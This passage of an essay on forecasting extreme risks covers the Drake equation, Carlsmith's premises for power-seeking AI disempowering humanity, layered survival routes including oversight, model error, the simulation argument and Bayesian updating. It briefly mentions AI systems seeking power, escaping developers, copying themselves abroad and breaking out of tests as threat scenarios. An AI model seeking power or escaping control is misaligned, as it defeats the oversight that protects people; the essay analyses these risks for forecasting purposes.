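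(1 − 10^-9)^(10^11) ≈ e^-100 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44.

They then drew each factor at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws, so the answer from the single guesses was wrong by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

When the factors vary, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies pull that average up. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about nine. One or two very low factors are enough to leave the galaxy empty, and with nine factors that happens quite often.

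Sandberg and colleagues made two estimates for the real equation. In the first, they repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. In the second, they used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. The rate at which life originates was by far the most uncertain, and they gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because nobody knows how hard the chemistry is. Finally, they took into account that we have found no aliens.

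| Estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of published values | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, allowing for the lack of any sign of aliens | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The last row covers a wide range because it depends on how aliens would have behaved. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars barely changes the estimate. If civilisations tend to settle whole galaxies, their absence here is much stronger evidence.

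The 52% depends heavily on the range of 50 orders of magnitude for the origin of life. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, uncertainty about this one gives a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Someone who could justify a much narrower range would get a different answer. But the argument against single guesses doesn't depend on the exact width of the range, since even the published values, which Sandberg and colleagues consider overconfident, give a 30% chance.

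The equation also estimates only how many civilizations we could detect. To estimate the chance of a hostile arrival, we would have to add factors for distance, travel, timing and intent, none of which is known better than the factor for the origin of life.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The closest equivalent for AI is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that nobody can control will permanently disempower humanity. This is broader than human extinction caused by AI, because it includes outcomes in which people survive.

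He has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world are good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and their answers appear in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* In the table, each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true, and each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that row.

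| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
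| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". When he used low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Someone impressed by progress since 2021 might treat the first two premises as certain. Leaving the other four unchanged would then give 9.9%, close to his revised estimate.

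The breakdown is more useful for locating a disagreement than for producing a total. The superforecasters gave the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability that Carlsmith did, but gave the last three about a fiftieth of his. They expected dangerous systems to be tempting to build, but they also expected people to stop them, so arguing with them about how fast AI is improving would not address the main disagreement. Carlsmith regards the last premise, which he put at 95% and they put at 40%, as largely a question of ethics, so part of the gap is not about what will happen.

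### A Drake-style estimate for AI

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies the method of Sandberg and colleagues to Carlsmith's premises. Its data come from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step towards a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, assuming that somebody builds AGI but with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives an overall probability of 18.7%. When asked for that probability directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

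The essayist then ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he or she multiplied a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline result, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the simulated risks.

The essayist attributes the low figure to an asymmetry. If one step in a chain has a probability of 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, however likely the other steps are. A low estimate for one step therefore lowers the total more than a high estimate can raise it. The essayist concludes that people who worry about AI have systematically overestimated the risk because they ignored their own uncertainty.

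The asymmetry explains why so many of the simulated worlds are fairly safe, but it doesn't imply that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%.

### One trial or a hundred billion

Whether the galaxy is empty depends on the outcome at every star. If each of n stars has the same chance p of hosting aliens, but we don't know p, the chance of an empty galaxy is the average of (1 − p)^n over the values p might have. When n is 100 billion, a small change in p can make a large difference to (1 − p)^n.

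If we know that p is exactly one in a billion, the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10^-44. If p is instead equally likely to be two in a billion or zero, its average value is the same, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%, because a civilisation is impossible if p is zero.

The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument either happens to us or doesn't, so n is 1. The chance of escaping it is the average of (1 − p), which equals 1 minus the average of p. Spreading the possible values of p further apart doesn't change this chance as long as their average stays the same.

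Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be easy, moderately hard or very hard, and the risk of catastrophe in these scenarios is 0.1%, 5% and 50% respectively. Among 3,000 planets like ours, with a thousand in each scenario, we would expect 1 catastrophe in the first group, 50 in the second and 500 in the third. That is 551 in 3,000, or 18.4%, the same as if the risk were 18.4% on every planet. Our credence in catastrophe should therefore be 18.4%, even though we probably live in a world where the risk is 5% or less.

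The headline figure is low because of the choice of average. The geometric mean of odds for these three scenarios is 3.6%. That might be a reasonable way to pool three people's considered forecasts, for the reasons given in the previous section, but these scenarios are three ways the world could be. Anyone who charged £3.60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens would lose about £15 a ticket on average.

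The same thing happens in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The ordinary average of its simulated worlds is roughly 10% to 15%, and nearly all of the drop to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean instead. Drawing the answers at random can't lower the ordinary average, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. (The 18.7% is higher because the survey's average answers are geometric means of odds, which move averages above 50% closer to 100%.) Each simulated world also combines the opinions of up to six people, so it isn't anyone's considered forecast.

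The spread is still useful because it shows which questions to investigate. In the survey, answers about whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI were among those that best separated the safe worlds from the dangerous ones. If research could settle that question, our credence might move far above or below the average. Until then, the average is the right probability to use.

### How a list of steps distorts the total

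Random drawing also treats the steps as unrelated, and the essayist admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it's easy. If we think the two cases are equally likely, each step has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The correct answer is 41%, halfway between 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. Once the first step has happened, the odds that AI is hard to control are 9 to 1, which raises the chance of the second step from 50% to 82%.

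A forecaster who fails to make that adjustment at every step will underestimate the total, and the error grows with the number of steps. The superforecasters may have made this mistake, because their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall probability that all six are true was 1%. Some of that gap may arise because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' products.

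Carlsmith points out that the number of steps also matters because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 90% would give ten certain premises a joint probability of 35%. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

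A list can also leave out routes to the same disaster. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all three of Carlsmith's properties. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that he biases readers towards low estimates by asking whether we will avoid a catastrophe rather than whether we will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly suggests that it may be more natural to think of the risk as having many alternative routes than as requiring a long series of steps.

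The choice of framing can change the estimate a great deal. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, our chance of surviving is only 33%. In this framing, reluctance to give high probabilities makes the future look worse. Neither framing is neutral, but trying both at least shows a forecaster how much the answer depends on the wording.

Detailed scenarios can also push an estimate up. "An AI model escapes its developers, copies itself abroad and shuts down a power grid" may sound more likely than "an AI model shuts down a power grid", because it explains how the shutdown would happen. It can't be more likely, since every case of the first is also a case of the second. When each event in a story leads naturally to the next, it's easy to forget how many other things could happen at each point. Films about alien invasions can have the same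 effect. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". The usual remedy is to write down a probability for each step, though this brings back the bias toward low estimates.

### Starting from the ways we survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual question around and ask how humanity could survive. They give four ways:

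- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us.
- Oversight: we can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Several imaginary forecasters show how widely the result can vary:

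| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable because each way of surviving faces its own serious difficulty. Investment in AI is enormous, countries and companies have reasons to break a ban, powerful systems may compete with us for resources, and oversight would have to keep working almost perfectly as AI improves. They conclude that the probability of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". To stay below 5%, a person who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident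 that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed.

This is a good challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk without saying how we will avoid it. But the 5% covers a few thousand years, not just this century, and it is much harder to believe that a technical barrier or a ban would last that long. "Doom" also includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy, so the figure isn't comparable with the XPT's 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100.

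The moderate optimist's 6.25% assumes exactly four layers. A fifth, for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, would cut it to 3.1% if it also had a 50% chance of working. If Cappelen and colleagues left out ways to survive, their method overstates the risk, whereas any ways to fail that Carlsmith left out would make his estimate too low.

Correlation, on the other hand, raises both totals. Someone who gives the pessimist and the strong optimist each an even chance of being right has an average figure of 50% for each layer, the same as the moderate optimist. But her probability of doom is 32.8%, halfway between the pessimist's 65.6% and the strong optimist's 0.01%, and more than five times the moderate optimist's.

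### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why that assumption matters so much when the calculated probability is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives us only P(X | A). In their example, the report calculates a risk of one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is

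(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help. Even if the report had put the risk at zero, the total would still be one in a million.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. *AI Survival Stories* also contains an arithmetic slip. It puts the probability of doom at between 24% and 81% for someone who gives each of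 the four ways of surviving a chance of between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

Such mistakes are only one source of error. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

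Particle colliders provide a case closer to human extinction. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a kind of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known in advance that the flaw wasn't hiding a danger.

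Physicists have quoted even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster there. For anyone to actually hold that credence, the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the chance of disaster given the mistake would also have to be below 10^-40, and no human argument is that reliable. A second, independent argument does help. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. The collider's published safety case works roughly this way, using three arguments that each serve as a backup if the others fail.

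### Why strange claims don't all get 1%

The second term is the chance that the experts are wrong multiplied by the chance of the event *if* they are wrong. So even if there is always a 1% chance that the experts are wrong, it doesn't follow that there is at least a 1% chance of an alien invasion. If their argument against an invasion is wrong, an invasion still might not happen.

Turchin's reasoning implied a chance of at most about one in 13 million that a hostile alien force arrives by 2100. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this reasoning is badly flawed, and that if it is, the chance of an arrival is one in 10,000. The total is then about one in 930,000, which is fourteen times the original estimate but still very low. It would reach 1% only if an arrival were certain whenever the reasoning was flawed.

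Lotteries show the same limit. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, there may be one chance in a thousand that someone has rigged the draw. But you have no reason to think they rigged it in your favour, so your chance of winning stays at one in ten million. If we raised every ticket's chance to one in a million to allow for error, we would expect ten winners. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's similar remark that nobody could run a lottery if we couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

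They also consider the objection that dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some way that physics has missed. They reply that no known mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out when we decide what to do. The possibility of model error makes a claim more probable only if there is some reason to expect the claim to be true once the argument against it has failed.

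For AI, the calculated figures are often large enough that model error makes less difference, and it can move them either way. If there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's breakdown is badly wrong, his 5% estimate becomes 4.2% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 8% if it is 20%. Model error matters far more to the strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories*. If she admits a 10% chance that her view is wrong, and a 5% risk of doom in that case, her 0.01% estimate becomes about 0.5%, fifty times higher. Extreme pessimists have to make the same correction. Someone whose argument puts the risk of doom at 99.9%, but who is only 90% sure of the argument and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should have a credence of about 91%.

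## Putting a number on the simulation hypothesis

Base rates and chains of steps estimate how likely an event is, but credences in the simulation hypothesis usually start from a count of people. If far more people with experiences like ours live inside computers than outside them, perhaps we should expect to be inside one too. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) turned this idea into a formula. The best-known credences that build on it range from 0.1% to almost 50%.

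### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Philosophers call this substrate independence, because it means that a mind depends on the pattern of processing, whether cells or silicon carry it out. He needs to assume only that copying a brain's computations in fine enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would produce experience. A program that merely behaves like a person might not be enough.

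He then estimates the computing power required. A human brain performs perhaps 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for some 50 years each, so he calculates that simulating every human mind in history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His inputs multiply to about ten times that, which makes no difference to the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate our entire mental history in a tiny fraction of a second. Simulating the surrounding world would take little computing power by comparison, because simulators could leave out most of the Earth's interior and add microscopic detail when somebody used a microscope.

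Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws and resources allow. An ancestor simulation is one that such a civilisation runs of its own past, or of something similar. The share of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

- f_P is the share of human-level civilisations that reach a posthuman stage.
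- f_I is the share of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations and can afford to.
- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those interested civilisations runs.

The product f_P × f_I × N is the number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 in the denominator counts the original. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every original, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. For f_sim to be 1% with the other values unchanged, only about one posthuman civilisation in ten million could be interested.

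N could be far larger than a million. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations reach a posthuman stage, almost none that do are interested in running ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The formula also assumes that simulated histories contain, on average, about as many people as original ones. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A patch for the simulation argument*, showed that this assumption can fail. Suppose 99 civilisations of 100 billion people each run a thousand simulations of their past, while one civilisation never becomes posthuman but lasts long enough for 10^18 people to live in it. The formula puts f_sim at 99.9%, but only about 1% of people live in simulations. They proposed two repairs, one assuming that the early phase of a civilisation doesn't vary enormously in length and the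 other using what we know about our own place in history.

Bostrom's last step is to turn a fraction of a population into a credence, using what he calls a bland indifference principle: if a share x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your credence that you are in a simulation should be x. He compares this to learning that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Until you have a test, your credence that you carry it should be 60%. He adds that if almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, almost everyone wins.

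The principle covers only uncertainty about which observer you are. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not require us to treat rival theories as equally likely, so we can't use it to divide our credence among the three claims.

### From three claims to one number

Someone who is certain that civilisations destroy themselves can accept every step above and still give the simulation hypothesis a credence near zero. Bostrom notes that people often accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

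The argument does restrict which combinations of credences a person can hold, as *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012) spells out. If you are 70% confident that one of the first two claims is true, you must give the third a credence of at least 30%. By the indifference principle, your credence that you live in a simulation should then be about 30% or more. That figure depends on how likely you think the first two claims are.

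Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we divide our credence "roughly evenly" among the three possibilities in his simulation argument, which would give the simulation hypothesis about a third. *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom 2005) gives it "something like 20%" because we have no strong evidence for or against any of the three. This lack of evidence is a reason to avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, but it would support 10% or 40% about as well as 20%.

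The philosopher David Chalmers puts the obstacles into a longer list of what he calls sim blockers, which includes Bostrom's first two claims. He concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably simulated. His estimate therefore accounts for the possibility that simulated people can't be conscious, instead of assuming beforehand that they can. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, quotes Chalmers's probability that we are simulated, from his 2022 book *Reality+*, as "at least 25 percent or so".

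Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, considers a sceptic who gives only a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that unsimulated people would create many of them. If the two are independent, she should still have a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. If she gave each a 50% chance, her credence should be 25%.

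The astronomer David Kipping merges Bostrom's first two claims into one. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, compares a hypothesis on which nobody ever runs such simulations with one on which somebody does, and gives each a prior of 50%. Even if simulations exist, one civilisation is the unsimulated original, so with N_sim simulated realities in total the chance that we are in one is

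½ × N_sim / (N_sim + 1).

A single simulated reality gives 25%, and a million give 49.99995%. However many there are, the answer stays below one half.

Kipping is right that the huge number of possible simulations matters only if somebody runs them. But his 50% prior, like the 50% from Laplace's rule, depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and treating Bostrom's three claims as equally likely gives 33%. Kipping acknowledges that the simulation hypothesis might deserve a lower prior because it is more complex, and presents 50% as the most generous figure.

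Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, reaches a much higher figure by averaging the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by a million to one, and a 99% chance that there are no simulated people. Kipping's method gives a probability of just under 1% that we are simulated. The expected ratio, however, is 10,000 to 1, and Thomas argues that a high expected ratio means we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Using the expected ratio in effect gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people like us. Kipping gives these worlds no extra weight because he treats our existence as certain on both hypotheses. Two people who agree on every fact about future technology can therefore assign the simulation hypothesis probabilities of 1% and over 99%.

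Schwitzgebel defends a credence of 0.1% to 1% in the simulation hypothesis in a 2024 book. The top of that range matches the result for Chalmers's imaginary sceptic. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions but stays at 1% must be about 99% confident that one of his first two claims is true.

| Source | How the number arises | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2003) | Roughly equal shares for three claims | About 33% |
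| Bostrom (2005) | No strong evidence about any of the three | About 20% |
| Chalmers | What remains after allowing for sim blockers | At least about 25% |
| Kipping | Even odds on whether anyone runs simulations | Just under 50% |
| Thomas | Expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people | Much more likely than not |
| Schwitzgebel | Defended separately in a book | 0.1% to 1% |

### Could simulated people be conscious, and would anyone make them?

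The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts the assumption about minds. He suspects that felt experience depends on biological processes, such as the electrical oscillations that arise as ions move across the membranes of neurons. A computer could represent those oscillations without having them. He also questions what a "perfect" simulation of a brain would be, since it isn't clear how closely the timing of each simulated neuron would have to match the original.

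Chalmers replies that a simulation needs only to be humanlike. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could have fired a femtosecond later than it did, so nothing important can depend on timing that exact. He argues that the parts of a computer really affect one another in patterns, so a simulation can reproduce the structure of the oscillations as well as describe it. He also suspects that surgeons could replace a person's neurons one by one without her reporting that her experience was fading. If this happens in the coming decades, it will give us some evidence. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) answers that he aimed to show that some of the main reasons people give for substrate independence are bad.

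Neither of them treats the question as settled, so a reasonable person could give the biological view a 50% chance of being right. Bostrom's 20% assumes that simulations can be conscious, so she should halve it to 10%. To lower it from 20% to 0.1% for this reason alone, she would have to be 99.5% sure that no simulation could be conscious.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* (2023), Harris disputes the figure for interest, f_I. Simulated people could run simulations of their own, and so could the people inside those, but the computer at the bottom does all the work. Somebody lower down might switch off the whole stack above them if that computer runs out of capacity, or if they fear that it will. A civilisation that can't rule out being in a simulation therefore puts itself at risk by starting one. Harris, developing an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene, concludes that posthuman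 civilisations will probably abstain. Unlike cutting carbon emissions, abstaining benefits each civilisation whatever the others do.

Bostrom responds in *The Simulation Argument* that nearly all posthuman civilisations would have to abstain from running simulations. In the example above, one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman and each interested one runs a million simulations. If 99.99% of posthuman civilisations were too frightened to run any, there would still be ten simulated histories for every original, and f_sim would be 91%. A few rule-breakers inside an otherwise cautious civilisation could have the same effect. Harris gives a good reason to raise one's credence in the second claim, but under the formula, fear can keep f_sim low only if abstention is nearly unanimous. Harris acknowledges that the fear also depends on civilisations taking the simulation hypothesis seriously.

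### Does a fraction settle what you should believe?

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) accepts that simulated people will probably far outnumber the rest of us, and rejects only the step from that fraction to your credence that you are simulated. Suppose more than 90% of humanlike beings are simulated, and that last night you stubbed your toe in such a peculiar way that almost nobody else has had the same experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Nearly all simulated people are sumans, so well over 85% of everyone is. If you apply the indifference principle to this property, you should be more than 85% confident that you are a suman. But you know you had the experience, so you can be a suman only if you are human. The principle therefore implies both that you are probably simulated and that you are probably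 human.

The defender could try banning contrived properties, but Weatherson argues that any purely formal rule that excludes "suman" also excludes "simulated". The defender therefore needs to show that our evidence is neutral about whether we are simulated, and Weatherson doubts that it is. On some theories of evidence, seeing a dagger gives you different evidence from seeing a simulated dagger, even if the two feel identical. He concludes that you may be confident of being human even if you know that most humanlike beings are not.

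Bostrom maintains that Weatherson has misread the principle. He also challenges Weatherson's position with a series of worlds in which the simulated share of people rises from 98% to 99.9%, then 99.9999%, and finally 100%. In the last world you must be simulated, and it would be odd for your credence in being simulated to stay low until then and jump to certainty. Weatherson's theory of evidence also provides little reassurance in practice, because a simulated person would make the same argument with the same confidence and be wrong.

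Birch thinks the argument is selective about which evidence we can trust. It relies on our physics to show that posthuman computers could run huge numbers of simulations. But to apply the indifference principle, it has to assume that we have no good evidence about whether our own hands are physical, since any such evidence should override the fraction of observers who are simulated. We would then know more about the limits of planet-sized computers than about our own hands, which would be strange.

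Bostrom answers that if we are not in a simulation, our physics is reliable and the argument holds, and if we are, then simulations exist and the third claim is true. Birch objects that the third claim doesn't follow, because our simulators might have run only one simulation, on machines far weaker than our apparent physics allows. In his modified DNA example, you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You have no reason to believe the 60% unless you have a reason to think you are a non-carrier, and in that case you should base your credence on that reason directly. The objection doesn't show that we aren't in a simulation, but it seems a serious problem for any precise number, because our evidence that N is large is reliable only if we aren't in one.

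### Starting from a low prior

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that we should start by giving the simulation hypothesis a credence close to zero. He compares the hypothesis with the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which fits all our observations so far but which nobody should take seriously. He concludes that our priors must favour worlds whose unobserved parts resemble the observed ones. Schwarz thinks a simulation either deceives us about having bodies or adds a hidden outer layer to reality, and that both possibilities deserve negligible credence. He adds that most programs able to produce experiences would probably produce chaotic fragments, so our orderly experiences are further evidence against a simulation.

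Schwarz supports this with a parallel case. Some physical theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived brains with false memories that form out of random fluctuations. If they outnumber ordinary people who have the same experiences, indifference implies that you are probably one of them. But the physics behind that prediction includes facts such as our living on a planet, which would be false if you were a Boltzmann brain. Schwarz concludes that we should give up indifference and keep the physics. Crawford had used the same comparison against Bostrom in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). Bostrom replied that the fault lies with the theories that predict so many of these brains. He says that cosmologists now mostly treat that prediction as a reason to reject a theory.

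Chalmers denies that the two cases are alike. He holds that trees and planets in a simulation would be real things made of computation, so most of our beliefs would still be true and the physics would not undermine itself. Schwarz accepts that this may make the simulation hypothesis coherent, but still sees no reason to believe in an extra layer we can't observe. He admits that his argument begs the question against anyone who already thinks we are simulated.

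The discount has to be drastic. If each simulated person had only a millionth of the weight of an unsimulated one, but there were a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, the odds would still be 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated. To keep the credence negligible, Schwarz has to cap the total weight of simulated people, however many there are, which brings back the awkward jump at 100%. A reader who finds the jump easier to accept than the conclusion can reasonably agree with Schwarz, and her credence may then be well below even Schwitzgebel's.

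### A count with no deadline

Counting observers can give a very different answer from counting simulations. Schwitzgebel imagines a society that runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and a single simulation of a planet with a billion inhabitants. Almost all the simulations are tiny, but a simulated person is a thousand times more likely to be on the planet than alone in a room. Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in single-life simulations only if these outnumbered full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one.

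Schwitzgebel doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since small simulations may take much less computing power. He thinks that whatever credence you give the simulation hypothesis, a substantial part of it should go to simulations so small or brief that much of what you believe about the world is false. Chalmers answers that small simulations are harder to build than they look. If only New York is simulated, a New Yorker may still remember in detail what a friend in California said on a long video call, and the obvious way to produce that memory is to simulate the friend.

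Hardly anything we expect to see would much change the probability that we are simulated, because daily life would look the same either way. The main exception would be running ancestor simulations ourselves. Bostrom and Kipping both think this would make it very probable that we are simulated, because it would show that civilisations can and do run them. Harris thinks it could count either way, since it would also be evidence against our living in a simulation whose operators prevent us from running our own. Thomas also warns against assuming that it would raise the probability. Developments in AI affect the probability indirectly, through terms such as f_P, the share of civilisations that survive long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations.

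The probability that we live in a simulation also isn't tied to a date. Getting safely to 2100 would not lower it, and would even raise it slightly, because the first of the three claims would become a little less likely.

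## Updating on what has been observed

A prior can come from a base rate, a chain of premises or a count of simulated people. You then update it with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. People often consider only the first probability. We would expect to see an AI agent break out of a test if AI is hard to control, and we might expect to see strange lights if aliens are visiting, but we could easily have seen these things even if both claims were false.

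### How far evidence can move a credence

Suppose you have a 1% credence in a claim, and you then see evidence that is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Your prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 99, which is a credence of 5/104, or about 4.8%. Your credence has risen almost fivefold, but you should still think the claim is very probably false.

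The same evidence has different effects on the priors from earlier sections:

| Prior | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 9 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 0.04% | 0.2% | About 2,500 |
| 1 in 13 million | 1 in 2.6 million | About 13 million |

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the last column expresses in numbers. An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence we would be very unlikely to see if the claim were false. Such evidence needn't be spectacular. A film of a glowing orb is spectacular, but if balloons and camera faults produce a film like it one time in ten, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 10. Several dull observations can together be stronger evidence, provided they are independent. Two with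 a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25, which would raise a credence of 1% to 20%.

The slogan doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary. Someone who starts with a 0.04% credence in AI extinction needs evidence nearly 300 times stronger to reach 50% than someone who starts at 10%. They could agree about the strength of every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough. A sceptic who responds to each new observation by repeating the slogan is only restating a prior.

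### Whether very capable AI is coming

An AI catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes has two main requirements. Somebody has to build very capable systems, and those systems have to escape human control and do great harm. People often cite evidence for the first requirement as if it also supported the second.

AI models are improving quickly, whereas we might expect progress to be slowing if very capable AI were a long way off. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

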